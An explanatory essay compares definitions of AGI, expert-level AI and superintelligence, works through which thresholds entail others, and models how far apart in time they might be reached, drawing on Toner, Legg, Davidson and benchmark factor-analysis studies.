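# Are human-level, expert-level and superhuman AI one threshold or several?

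## What do people mean by human-level, expert-level and superhuman AI?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) usually give a date for reaching a threshold, which is a level of ability that an AI system either meets or does not. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI whose abilities are as broad as a human's. Forecasters also use thresholds within one field, such as an AI that outdoes every living mathematician, and thresholds well above AGI. The highest is artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive (mental rather than physical) tasks. Whether AI would reach these levels together or years apart matters to anyone who plans around a forecast, and it depends partly on how the levels are defined.

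In the early 2000s each working AI system did one job, such as reading postcodes or filtering spam, and a few researchers wanted a name for a machine that could do many. They called it "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). According to *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), Mark Gubrud had already used the term in a 1997 article on military technology, and Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of Google DeepMind, popularized it from 2001. For years a vague meaning was good enough. In 2026 Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, compared AGI to a cloud, which is a useful landmark from far away but not from inside. She argued that the best systems had by then met some people's definitions of AGI while falling well short of others'.

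A dispute in September 2026 supports her point. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. Legg thought it was too early to say so, as Constantin reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026). The AGI Society, a research association, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition or a test.

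### The definitions

OpenAI's definition comes from its 2018 charter. Morris and colleagues quote it and eight others, then set out their own scale, Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on tests that psychologists give to people. Legg explained what he calls minimal AGI in a Google DeepMind podcast episode, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a measure of learning in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) come from surveys in which AI researchers estimate when future milestones will be reached. The steps from Automated Coder to ASI come from *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by the forecasting group AI Futures Project of how AI might take over the work of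 AI research.

| Threshold | Whose | Which tasks, and how many | Human comparison | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | "Humans", whom the system must outperform | Highly autonomous |
| Competent AGI | Morris and colleagues | Most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | At least the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill | None |
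| Expert AGI | Morris and colleagues | The same | At least the 90th percentile of those adults | None |
| AGI (a score of 100%) | Hendrycks and colleagues | All of ten equally weighted mental abilities | A well-educated adult | None |
| Minimal AGI | Legg | Every cognitive task that people can typically do | A typical person | Experts search for failures and find none |
| Full AGI | Legg | The whole range of human cognition | The most extraordinary people | None |
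| Intelligence (a scale, with no pass mark) | Chollet | A stated scope of tasks | Humans with similar starting knowledge | Measures how efficiently a system learns |
| HLMI | Researcher surveys | Every task | Human workers | Better, cheaper and unaided |
| FAOL | Researcher surveys | Every occupation | Human workers | Full automation is possible, whether or not it happens |
| Automated Coder (AC) | AI Futures Project | All the coding at a leading AI project | The project's entire coding staff | None |
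| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI Futures Project | All AI research and development | The top human researcher | None |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | AI Futures Project | AI research | Above the project's top researcher by twice the gap between top and median | None |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI Futures Project | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top human experts, whom it at least equals | None |
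| ASI | AI Futures Project | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Above the best humans by twice the gap between the best and the median professional | None |

Levels of AGI classifies AI systems by performance and by breadth, which is either narrow or general. The performance levels are Emerging (about the level of an unskilled human), Competent, Expert, Exceptional (99th percentile) and Superhuman (better than every human). A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks, so a Competent AGI may well be superhuman at a few. Hendrycks and colleagues score systems on ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, hearing and speed, and each ability counts for a tenth of the score.

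### Where the definitions differ

The definitions differ first in which tasks they cover. OpenAI's charter covers economically valuable work, which leaves out much of what people call intelligence. Morris and colleagues give artistic creativity and emotional intelligence as examples, though they concede that creativity sells books and that emotional intelligence may make someone a better chief executive. Their own levels cover only non-physical tasks. HLMI covers every task, so a machine that cannot lay bricks does not qualify, however good it is at mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues test the abilities that work depends on, such as recalling the gist of a story or keeping to a beat. They call their target "human-level AI", distinguish it from "economy-level AI", and say they are not directly predicting automation.

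Readers easily overlook how many tasks a definition requires an AI to master. "Most", "virtually all" and "every" sound similar, but AI abilities are very uneven, so a system can meet one of these standards and fail another. The usual word for this unevenness is jaggedness, which means that one system is superhuman at some tasks and worse than most people at others. In late 2025, Legg gave the example of systems that spoke about 150 languages but had trouble counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram.

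Morris and colleagues don't set a percentage for "most", but they guess that it would be very high, though less than 100. Legg allows no exceptions. His test would begin with a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which researchers know how people typically perform, and a single failure would mean that the system is not a minimal AGI. If the system passed them all, a team with full access to its internal workings would have a month or two to find any mental task that people can typically do and the system cannot.

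Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives the choice a mathematical form. On Majumdar's account a claim of generality has no meaning until someone states a family of tasks, a distribution μ (how often each task comes up), a measure of performance Π and a budget B of computing, time and other resources. One can then score an agent A by its average over tasks τ,

G = E<sub>τ∼μ</sub>[Π(τ, A; B)],

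or by the highest level θ that it reaches on all but a small fraction δ of tasks. These can give opposite verdicts. Suppose an even system scores 90 out of 100 on every task, while a jagged one scores 100 on nine tasks in ten and 0 on the rest. Both average 90. Set δ at 5%, and the even system keeps its 90 while the jagged one drops to 0.

Most published results are averages over a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Majumdar stresses that such an average describes that particular mix of tasks. A slightly different mix may include a cluster of tasks that the system fails (a "cliff set"), and the claim that the system is general would then no longer hold.

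The choice of comparison group matters most where the human range, the distance between ordinary and best human performance, is wide. The percentiles in *Levels of AGI* refer to adults who have the skill in question, so researchers would compare an AI's English prose only with that of people fluent in English. This makes Competent AGI much harder to reach than it sounds. In Japanese translation, for example, the AI would have to match the median adult who can translate Japanese, who is rather good at it, rather than the median of all adults, who cannot do it at all. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) seems to switch between these two comparison groups. It defines AGI as median human level on most cognitive tasks and equates this with Competent AGI, but the two standards match only on tasks that nearly everyone can do.

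Legg is an author of both papers. He also helps direct the DeepMind Institute, whose launch essay, Constantin reports, defines AGI as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. That is closer to his "full AGI", which includes producing new theories of physics and great symphonies, than to his minimal one. Legg has therefore put his name to several thresholds. He would not see a contradiction, since he thinks of AGI as a range of levels, but anyone who quotes "DeepMind's definition of AGI" needs to specify which one.

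At the upper end, Genewein and colleagues define ASI as a system that reliably outperforms an organization of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. They limit the technology because people become more capable as their tools improve, and a group with unlimited choice of tools could build an ASI and use it to solve the problem.

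Some definitions include cost. Tom Davidson, who studies AI forecasting, required programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and "for no more money than it would cost for a human to do it", as quoted in New Savanna's *A useful definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence)* (2022). HLMI also has a cost condition, but the definition from Morris and colleagues does not. Theirs depends on what a system could do, even if law, custom or safety concerns keep people from using it. A machine that did a mathematician's work at ten times a mathematician's salary could therefore meet their definition but not the one for HLMI.

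OpenAI's charter makes autonomy part of AGI. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate six-step scale, from no AI to AI as an independent agent, because people may prefer to keep a very capable system under close direction. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definition, rates their scheme highly for being explicit about autonomy but less highly for its percentiles, which need further specification. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) makes autonomy part of the level itself. It counts an AI that does most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy as only a partial AGI, while a full AGI must work autonomously on roughly all intellectual tasks and learn efficiently.

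Definitions of these levels usually say what a system "can" do without saying how reliably it must do it. A system that solves a problem on half its attempts can, in a sense, solve it, but no firm would accept that success rate from an accountant. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus includes human-like reliability in his definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues agree to the extent that they think a model that does mathematics but isn't reliably correct does not yet perform well enough to count.

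Chollet objects to measuring a system by what it can do. *On the Measure of Intelligence* treats skill as the output of intelligence, which it defines as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some scope of tasks, given its priors (what it knew at the outset), its experience and how far it had to generalize. Chollet argues that with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, developers could produce a system that excels at any number of tasks but can barely generalize beyond them. Performance-based definitions can partly address this objection by including learning among the tasks. Morris and colleagues do so, and Hendrycks and colleagues give a tenth of their score to storing new information in long-term memory. But neither group adjusts the other scores for the amount of training behind them, as Chollet would.

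### Which thresholds entail which

Threshold A entails threshold B if no possible system could meet A and miss B. This holds when A covers every task that B covers, requires at least as good performance on each, allows no more exceptions and includes all of B's side conditions. If any of these fails, it is usually easy to describe a system that meets A and misses B.

Each level defined by Morris and colleagues entails the levels below it, since a system that reaches the 99th percentile on most tasks also reaches the 90th and the 50th. A Superhuman AI Researcher entails an Automated Coder because it automates all of AI research, including coding. ASI, as AI Futures Project defines it, entails TED-AI. If m is the median professional's ability at a task and b is the best human's, TED-AI requires b and ASI requires b + 2(b − m), which is never below b because b is at least as large as m. With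 m at 100 and b at 130, TED-AI requires 130 and ASI requires 190. TED-AI also entails Expert AGI and Competent AGI, provided that all three terms refer to the same list of cognitive tasks.

HLMI very nearly entails OpenAI's charter definition, since machines that do every task better than human workers, unaided, outperform humans at most valuable work. HLMI also seems to imply FAOL, because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, and machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably fill every occupation. Yet the median dates for HLMI and FAOL that AI Futures Project cites from a 2023 survey of researchers are 69 years apart. The respondents may think that a job involves more than its individual tasks, or the wording may have swayed them. If it was the wording, the gap between the forecasts doesn't reflect a comparable gap between the thresholds.

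An AI can be superhuman in one field without being capable in others. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, sits at the Superhuman level of the DeepMind grid because it does its one task better than the world's top scientists, but it cannot do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter. An Automated Coder, or an AI that outdid every mathematician at mathematics, could be just as narrow.

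Conversely, breadth guarantees ability in a given field only if the field is large enough. Suppose an AI meets its bar on a share s of all tasks, and a field makes up a share f of them. In the worst case, all the failures fall inside the field, and the AI meets the bar on only 1 − (1 − s)/f of the field's tasks, or on none if that number is negative. An AI that succeeds at 98% of cognitive tasks could therefore fail half of a field that makes up 4% of them, and all of a field that makes up 2%. Read literally, the definition of TED-AI does not even entail an Automated Coder. It allows an AI that rivals the top experts at everything except programming, though hardly anyone expects one, given what they know about how developers build AI.

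An AI could outperform the average adult at every task without matching a professional at any of them. The average adult cannot audit a company or draft a patent, so an AI that did somewhat better could still be of no use to an accounting firm. Legg acknowledges in the podcast that minimal AGI would not necessarily revolutionize the world, because the typical person is not an Einstein either.

TED-AI does not entail minimal AGI. An AI could equal the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks but be unable to remember a simple rule from one week to the next. It would still count as TED-AI, because "virtually all" allows for that exception, but it would not be a minimal AGI, because Legg's definition allows no exceptions. It would also score below 100% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. The name "minimal AGI" is therefore misleading if it suggests the lowest level, since a system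 could reach higher levels without meeting Legg's definition.

The labels are also misleading at the top of the scale. Genewein and colleagues remark that an AI at only human-expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI, because no single person is an expert in everything. "ASI" also refers to more than one threshold. On some tasks, extra people don't help, so a large group does no better than its best member. An AI slightly above that level would meet Genewein and colleagues' threshold but lack the wide margin that AI Futures Project requires. On tasks where extra people help a great deal, an AI could have that margin over every individual but still do worse than ten thousand of them together, and so miss Genewein and colleagues' threshold.

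Chollet's measure differs from all of these because it is about how efficiently a system learns, not how skilled it is. A highly skilled system may learn inefficiently, for the reason he gives, and an excellent learner that has not yet studied anything would fail almost every test.

### Entailment and timing

If ASI entails TED-AI, then TED-AI cannot arrive after ASI. It might arrive twenty years earlier, or at the same time if one new model meets both definitions. Without an entailment, even the order is open, so superhuman mathematics could come before or after minimal AGI. But the lack of a logical connection is not evidence of a delay between two thresholds, since a single advance in AI could cross several unrelated ones at once.

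Researchers have often ordered the thresholds by how hard they looked. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, lists tests of rising difficulty. One requires a robot to enrol at a university, take classes as humans do and earn a degree. *What is AGI?* ranks the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's employment test as harder still. That test requires a machine to do the jobs that people do for pay. The order was a guess about engineering, and a machine could in principle do most paid work yet fail as a student.

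Toner argues that if AI had progressed smoothly, from mouse to chimpanzee to human or from preschooler to PhD graduate, it might have met the various definitions of AGI at roughly the same time, and the choice among them would hardly have mattered. Because progress is jagged, she thinks there will likely be big gaps between meeting one definition and meeting another. Her argument depends on how AI abilities actually develop, which more careful definitions can't settle.

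## Why might these thresholds be reached at about the same time?

Many people once expected AI to pass the human-level thresholds in quick succession, and some still do. Their argument has three premises:

- AI abilities rise together, so a system that reaches human level at one mental task is close to it at the others.
- The human range is short compared with the pace of progress, so AI needs little time to get from an ordinary person's level to that of the best expert.
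- Passing the early thresholds speeds up progress towards the later ones.

Thresholds differ in how many tasks they cover and how well a system must do them. If abilities rise together, a system that can do most tasks will soon be able to do all of them. If the best people perform only slightly better than typical people, a system that matches typical people will soon match the best. Either condition could hold without the other. For example, AI might become average at everything in 2030 but not expert at anything until 2050. If AI progress sped up, both delays would be shorter.

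### The case for each premise

People who think abilities rise together usually point to a shared cause. Developers train a single large model to handle subjects as different as law and chemistry, and it tends to improve at both when they give it more computing power and better algorithms. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) combines these two inputs into one quantity, effective compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, each calculation counts double. The framework assumes that with enough effective compute, developers could train an AI to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a professional.

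In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, the clearest example Toner found of this outlook is a chart by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. It plots the growth of compute and labels OpenAI's GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high-schooler. The line then continues up to an automated AI researcher. The labels make sense only if a model's abilities resemble those of a child of that age in every area.

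Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that anyone can rank AI systems and people on one scale like this. They understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to weight those goals and environments. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give a very different number. They expect AI to keep combining superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make.

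If they are right, "smart high-schooler" is not a meaningful level for a language model. AI could still reach the thresholds at about the same time, though. That would require a common cause that lifts many abilities past their required levels within a few years, which could happen even if nobody can combine them into a single score.

The best-known argument for a short human range comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI. Scott Alexander explains it in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). Measured by neurons, brain structure or the amount of evolution required, the step from a mouse to a chimpanzee is immense and the step from an ordinary person to Einstein is trivial, though people tend to think of the two as about the same size. So if AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach the level of an ordinary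 person on 1 January 2040 and of Einstein the next day.

Alexander found this convincing until he saw historical data that the researcher Katja Grace had collected. Grace's project, AI Impacts, has since published estimates for several fields. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than 30 years for Go programs. Progress within the human range was much faster in labelling photographs. According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), programs took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, but only 3 more to match a trained one.

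How close together the thresholds fall depends on which ones are compared. Alexander points out that in September 2015 no program had ever beaten a professional Go player in a fair game, and six months later one beat the champion Lee Sedol. Go programs therefore reached the professional and superhuman levels at nearly the same time, but they had reached the beginner's level decades earlier. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to go from seeming dim to seeming brilliant.

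One of several explanations Alexander considered for the slow crossings is that computers are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so they only appear to spend decades at human level because their average happens to fall within the human range. In 2017, self-driving cars had faster reflexes than any driver and never got lost, but they coped badly with ice or with animals on the road. If this explanation is right, the slow crossings are mainly evidence against the premise that abilities rise together, and AI may still pass through the human range quickly on each part of the task. Alexander wasn't satisfied with it, because he found it surprising that the average would fall within the human range so often.

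The speed-up premise goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines. The modern version starts at an earlier stage of AI progress, when AI can do AI research and so could work out how to get good at whatever it is still bad at. Toner describes this as a standard reason for expecting jaggedness to go away, and says its proponents might be right.

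Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to 100%. In his best-guess scenario, this took about 12 years if humans did all the research and about 5 if AI took over more of it as it improved, so automation cut the gap by more than half but did not close it. When he varied the assumptions over many runs, the median was about 3 years, and the middle 80% of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The inputs were guesses made in 2023, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

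### A model of the gaps

Davidson also has a much simpler calculation, in which the time needed is roughly the required increase in effective compute divided by its average growth rate. He guessed that full automation would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, which is four orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, or about threefold, that takes eight years.

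The same idea works task by task. Suppose that on task i, AI falls short of the required level by an amount s<sub>i</sub>, and that progress removes r units of shortfall a year from every task. AI then reaches the required level on that task after

t<sub>i</sub> = s<sub>i</sub> / r years.

If a definition requires AI to reach a given level on a share q of the tasks, AI meets it on the earliest date by which it has reached that level on at least that share. This date is the q-th quantile of the dates on which AI reaches that level on each task.

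For example, AI might have shortfalls of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 on ten tasks, with each shrinking at a rate r of 1 a year. AI would reach "half the tasks" after 2 years, when it closes the fifth-smallest shortfall. It would reach "nine-tenths" after 6 years, when it closes the ninth, and "all" after 12 years, when it closes the tenth.

| The definition requires | Years from now, r = 1 | Years from now, r = 2 | Years from a date 30 years ago, r = 1 |
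|---|---|---|---|
| Half the tasks | 2 | 1 | 32 |
| Nine-tenths | 6 | 3 | 36 |
| All | 12 | 6 | 42 |

When the rate of progress doubles, the gaps halve. The gap between half and nine-tenths falls from 4 years to 2, and the gap between nine-tenths and all falls from 6 years to 3. So the time between two thresholds depends on the pace of progress as well as on how uneven AI's abilities are. Even AI with very uneven abilities could pass all the thresholds within a few months if progress were fast enough.

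The last column shows how far away the same three dates were thirty years earlier. Today, a forecaster who cares about all the tasks has to wait 12 years, six times as long as one who cares about half of them. Thirty years ago, the waits were 42 and 32 years, and few forecasters would have trusted their estimates to within a decade. Forecasters can treat the thresholds as practically one when they are far off, but need to distinguish them as they get closer.

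### Toner and Irving

Toner compares AGI to a cloud, a useful landmark only from far away, and the last column fits that comparison well. In the model, the choice of definition comes to matter even though AI never becomes more jagged. The gaps are 4 and 6 years throughout, but they were small compared with the wait when the thresholds were still far off.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied to her in June 2026 that the idea of generality had helped people predict the speed of progress. In the model, his claim is about r. Someone who thinks of AI as one general technology can estimate a single rate and apply it to all ten tasks, while someone who sees ten separate engineering problems must estimate ten rates and has no particular reason to expect translation, programming and legal research to improve in the same few years.

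Thirty years ago, getting the rate right mattered more than choosing a definition. A forecaster who guessed r = 1.5 when the truth was 1 would have put the three dates about 21, 24 and 28 years away instead of 32, 36 and 42. Each date would have been at least 10 years too early, and the date for all the tasks 14 years too early. Switching from the loosest definition to the strictest changed the date by only 10 years. Today the same mistake about the rate changes each date by at most 4 years, while the choice of definition still changes it by 10.

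So Toner and Irving can both be right. Generality helped predict roughly when AI would become very capable, but it is a poor guide to which of several nearby thresholds comes next. Toner recommends that people who predict AI will transform society name the milestone they think will do it. Her examples include fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as people, and AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. In the model, this means replacing the share q with a list of specific tasks. The date then depends on the listed task that AI takes longest to master, and it may be much earlier or later than the date for "most tasks".

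### How the premises change the dates

All ten abilities in the example improve by one unit a year, yet the "half" threshold is reached ten years before the "all" threshold. Improving at the same rate brings the thresholds close together only if the shortfalls are similar to begin with. Otherwise, the lagging abilities have to improve faster than the rest. People who infer from a shared cause that the thresholds will coincide often overlook this.

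To include the human range, suppose that the shortfalls are measured against an ordinary person's level, that AI has only just reached that level on the tasks with a shortfall of 0, and that expert level is h units higher on every task. AI then reaches expert level on each task h/r years after it reaches ordinary level. If h is 1, AI is an expert at half the tasks in year 3 and at all of them in year 13. If h is 5, it reaches those points in years 7 and 17. A short human range brings the ordinary and expert thresholds closer together, but the gap between half the tasks and all of them remains ten years. Even with h at 5, AI becomes an expert at half the tasks five years before it matches an ordinary person at all of them.

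A speed-up can shrink that ten-year gap. If the rate of progress doubles in year 2, when AI has reached the required level on half the tasks, AI reaches it on nine-tenths of them in year 4 instead of year 6, and on all of them in year 7 instead of year 12. To get from half the tasks to all of them within one year, the rate would have to rise tenfold, because 10 units of shortfall remain on the worst task. Davidson expected an AI that could do all cognitive tasks to multiply the effort going into AI software by more than ten, so he guessed that superintelligence would follow in less than a year. But he was describing what happens after AI can do all the tasks, and an AI that is still bad at some of them may be a less useful researcher.

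The size of the largest shortfall determines when AI can do "all tasks", if it ever can. If the worst task in the example were impossible for AI, AI would still reach half of the tasks in 2 years and nine-tenths in 6, but it would never reach all of them. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents an economic model in which tasks vary in complexity and technology automates ever more complex ones. It defines AGI as the ability to perform all the tasks that humans can. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks are, AI reaches AGI at a definite date, after 20 years in one simulated scenario and 5 in another. If there is no limit, some tasks always remain unautomated.

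In their "business-as-usual" scenario, which has no limit, technology automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If that fraction were 5%, AI could do half the tasks after about 14 years, 90% after about 45 and 99% after about 90, but it would never do them all. AI would still eventually meet most definitions of AGI, but it might never meet Legg's definition of minimal AGI, which allows no exceptions.

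Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI automation could affect the economy, rules out such stragglers by assumption. The share of tasks that AI can automate is

f(C) = f<sub>0</sub> + (1 − f<sub>0</sub>) · [log<sub>10</sub> C − (log<sub>10</sub> T − Δ)] / Δ,

where C is effective compute, f<sub>0</sub> is the share at the start, T is the compute needed for full automation, and Δ is the number of factors of ten between the start and T. Before that stretch the share stays at f<sub>0</sub>, and after it the share is 1. Suppose that f<sub>0</sub> is 20%, Δ is 4 and compute grows by half a factor of ten a year, as in Davidson's simple calculation. Full automation then takes eight years, and each further tenth of the tasks takes exactly one. The last tenth is no harder than the one before.

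In the ten-task example, by contrast, the last tenth takes half of the twelve years. The straight line keeps *GATE* simple, and the model accepts other curves, but anyone who uses the default assumes that the final tasks won't cause a delay. *GATE* acknowledges that its list of tasks is simplified and leaves out differences such as the one between mental and manual work.

Toner gives four reasons to expect AI to lag behind on some tasks. Developers can train a model intensively where they can check its answers, as in mathematics and programming, but it may take years to learn whether a business strategy was right. Some work depends on knowledge that is hard to give a model. One of Toner's colleagues manages grants through awkward university websites, with guidance that is partly out of date, and has to know whom to ask for an exception. In other settings, such as the military, an opponent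 is trying to make the AI fail. And hands-on experience helps with some mental tasks, such as advising on an experiment in a chemistry lab.

None of these shows that a task is out of reach, and Toner thinks AI is probably improving at many of these tasks. In the model, they are reasons for a large s<sub>i</sub> or a slow rate on particular tasks. Some would also reduce the effect of a speed-up in AI research, because a five-year business plan would still take five years to play out. However, a good enough AI might learn to judge strategies without waiting for the results.

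### What evidence would test the premises

To test whether abilities rise together, researchers could fix a long list of tasks in advance, state the level required for each, and record when AI reaches it. If the dates were close together, or if weaker abilities caught up with stronger ones, that would support the view that the thresholds coincide. Correlated scores would be weaker support, because in the ten-task example all the abilities improve together and the thresholds are still reached years apart. The list would also need to include tasks like the grant manager's, which benchmarks tend to leave out because they are hard to set up and score.

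The useful measure of the human range is the number of years AI takes to go from typical to professional to best human performance in each field. The choice of fields could easily bias the result. One commenter on Alexander's essay pointed out that people only hold contests between humans and computers where both have a reasonable chance of winning. Nobody held a long series of matches in spreadsheet arithmetic, for example. A history based on famous contests will therefore tend to include fields where AI crossed the human range slowly and miss those where it crossed quickly. Researchers could avoid this bias by choosing the fields before they know how AI does in them.

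The speed-up premise predicts that r will rise as AI takes over more of the research. A rise alone wouldn't prove the premise, because companies can also speed up progress by spending more. Davidson's framework helps to separate the two causes, because in it the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training runs is the sum of the growth rates of software efficiency, computation per dollar and spending. If software improved faster while the number of human researchers and the computing power for their experiments stayed about the same, automation would be the likely reason. Researchers would then have to check whether AI was also improving faster at the tasks it is worst at, since those determine when it meets the strictest definitions.

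## Do AI systems' abilities rise together?

AI systems' abilities mostly rise together on the tests that developers report. A language model that beats its rivals at mathematics usually beats them at history and programming too, and new models beat old ones at nearly everything. Researchers have measured the strength of this tendency using a method that psychologists developed for people. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single quantity, *g* or general intelligence, explained the pattern. The counterpart for AI is a common factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

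### How to find a common factor

The researcher starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the researcher standardizes each column by subtracting its average from every score and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The researcher then correlates each pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means that the scores on two benchmarks lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

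The simplest method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Each standardized column has a variance of 1, so K benchmarks have a total variance of K. If the weighted sum (the "first component") has a variance of λ, its share of the variance is λ/K. When every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r, this works out as

share = [1 + (K − 1)r] / K.

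Five benchmarks that all correlate at 0.8 therefore give a share of 84%. Five that don't correlate at all still give 20%, so the baseline for a reported share is 1/K, not zero. If one component "explains" 84% of the variance, one number per model is enough to reconstruct most of the table, but this doesn't identify a cause.

Factor analysis proper splits each benchmark's variance into a part shared with the other benchmarks and a part unique to it. A benchmark's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the square of the loading is the fraction of the benchmark's variance that the factor accounts for. The average of these squares is the factor's share of the total variance.

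The number of factors a study reports depends on its rule for deciding how many to keep, as well as on the models it tests. A strict rule, parallel analysis, shuffles each column at random many times and keeps only the factors that are larger than nearly all of those in the shuffled tables. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, used a looser rule, which keeps more factors, and counted eight, including long-document comprehension and social and ethical judgment. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three, which roughly correspond to comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

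### One strong factor

The best-known early result comes from Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-copies until 591 remained, and compared their scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people taking a wide range of mental tests. A single general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in the models' scores, while in people it usually accounts for 40 to 50%.

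This doesn't mean that language models are more "general" than people. The tests were long, with a median of 300 questions, so luck had little effect on the scores, which tends to raise correlations. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests also covered a narrower range of abilities than a full human test battery, and none measured spatial ability. For that reason, Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than artificial general intelligence. They left open whether it reflects intelligence or just achievement, meaning what a model has absorbed in training.

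Later studies of newer models had similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a leaderboard from July 2026. Among the 96 configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) with scores on all 12 benchmarks, the first component accounted for 79% of the variance. Four of the 12 benchmarks stand in for paid professional work or for multi-step work with software tools, but they did not form a separate factor under parallel analysis. When Zhu predicted each of these four from the other 11 benchmarks, a single average score accounted for 77% of the variation and three factors accounted for 81%, though this advantage disappeared with some prediction methods.

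### Is the factor getting weaker?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether the common factor has changed as AI has improved. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, but 58% of the scores are missing. Among the eight benchmarks with enough models in common, all 28 correlations are positive, and they average 0.82. Nineteen models have scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (short programming exercises) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component explains 90% of the variance in these models' scores on the five benchmarks.

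Krakauer then split the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four of the benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond. The last column gives the share that shuffled scores exceed only 5% of the time.

| Period | Models | Share of first component | Shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | No test |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 64% |
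| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | Too few models to test |

In Krakauer's interpretation, the factor was strongest while every company was training ever larger versions of the same kind of model. It weakened as companies specialized, and weakened further when reasoning models arrived, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through many steps before they answer.

The final figure, 64%, comes from only four models. The last column shows that even with seven models, random shuffling gives a share above 64% one time in twenty, and with four it would do so more often. The 64% is therefore consistent with a strong factor, a weak one or none.

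The earlier fall from 92% to 80% is better supported, since each of those periods has a clearly significant factor, but it still involves only 15 models. Rising scores could also explain it. The average score on the five core benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models bunch together near the top of a test, the differences between their scores shrink and noise makes up more of those differences. This lowers correlations even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

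Krakauer also finds signs of specialization beneath the common factor. After the first component is subtracted, seven of the ten correlations among the five core benchmarks are negative, and the average is −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as models gaining in one area at the expense of another, but the subtraction itself produces most of that average. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remainders add up to almost zero and can't all rise together. If the remainders summed to exactly zero and were equally spread out, their average correlation would have to be −0.25. The individual correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics correlates positively with graduate science (+0.59), while school word problems correlate positively with short programming exercises (+0.53) and negatively with graduate science (−0.80).

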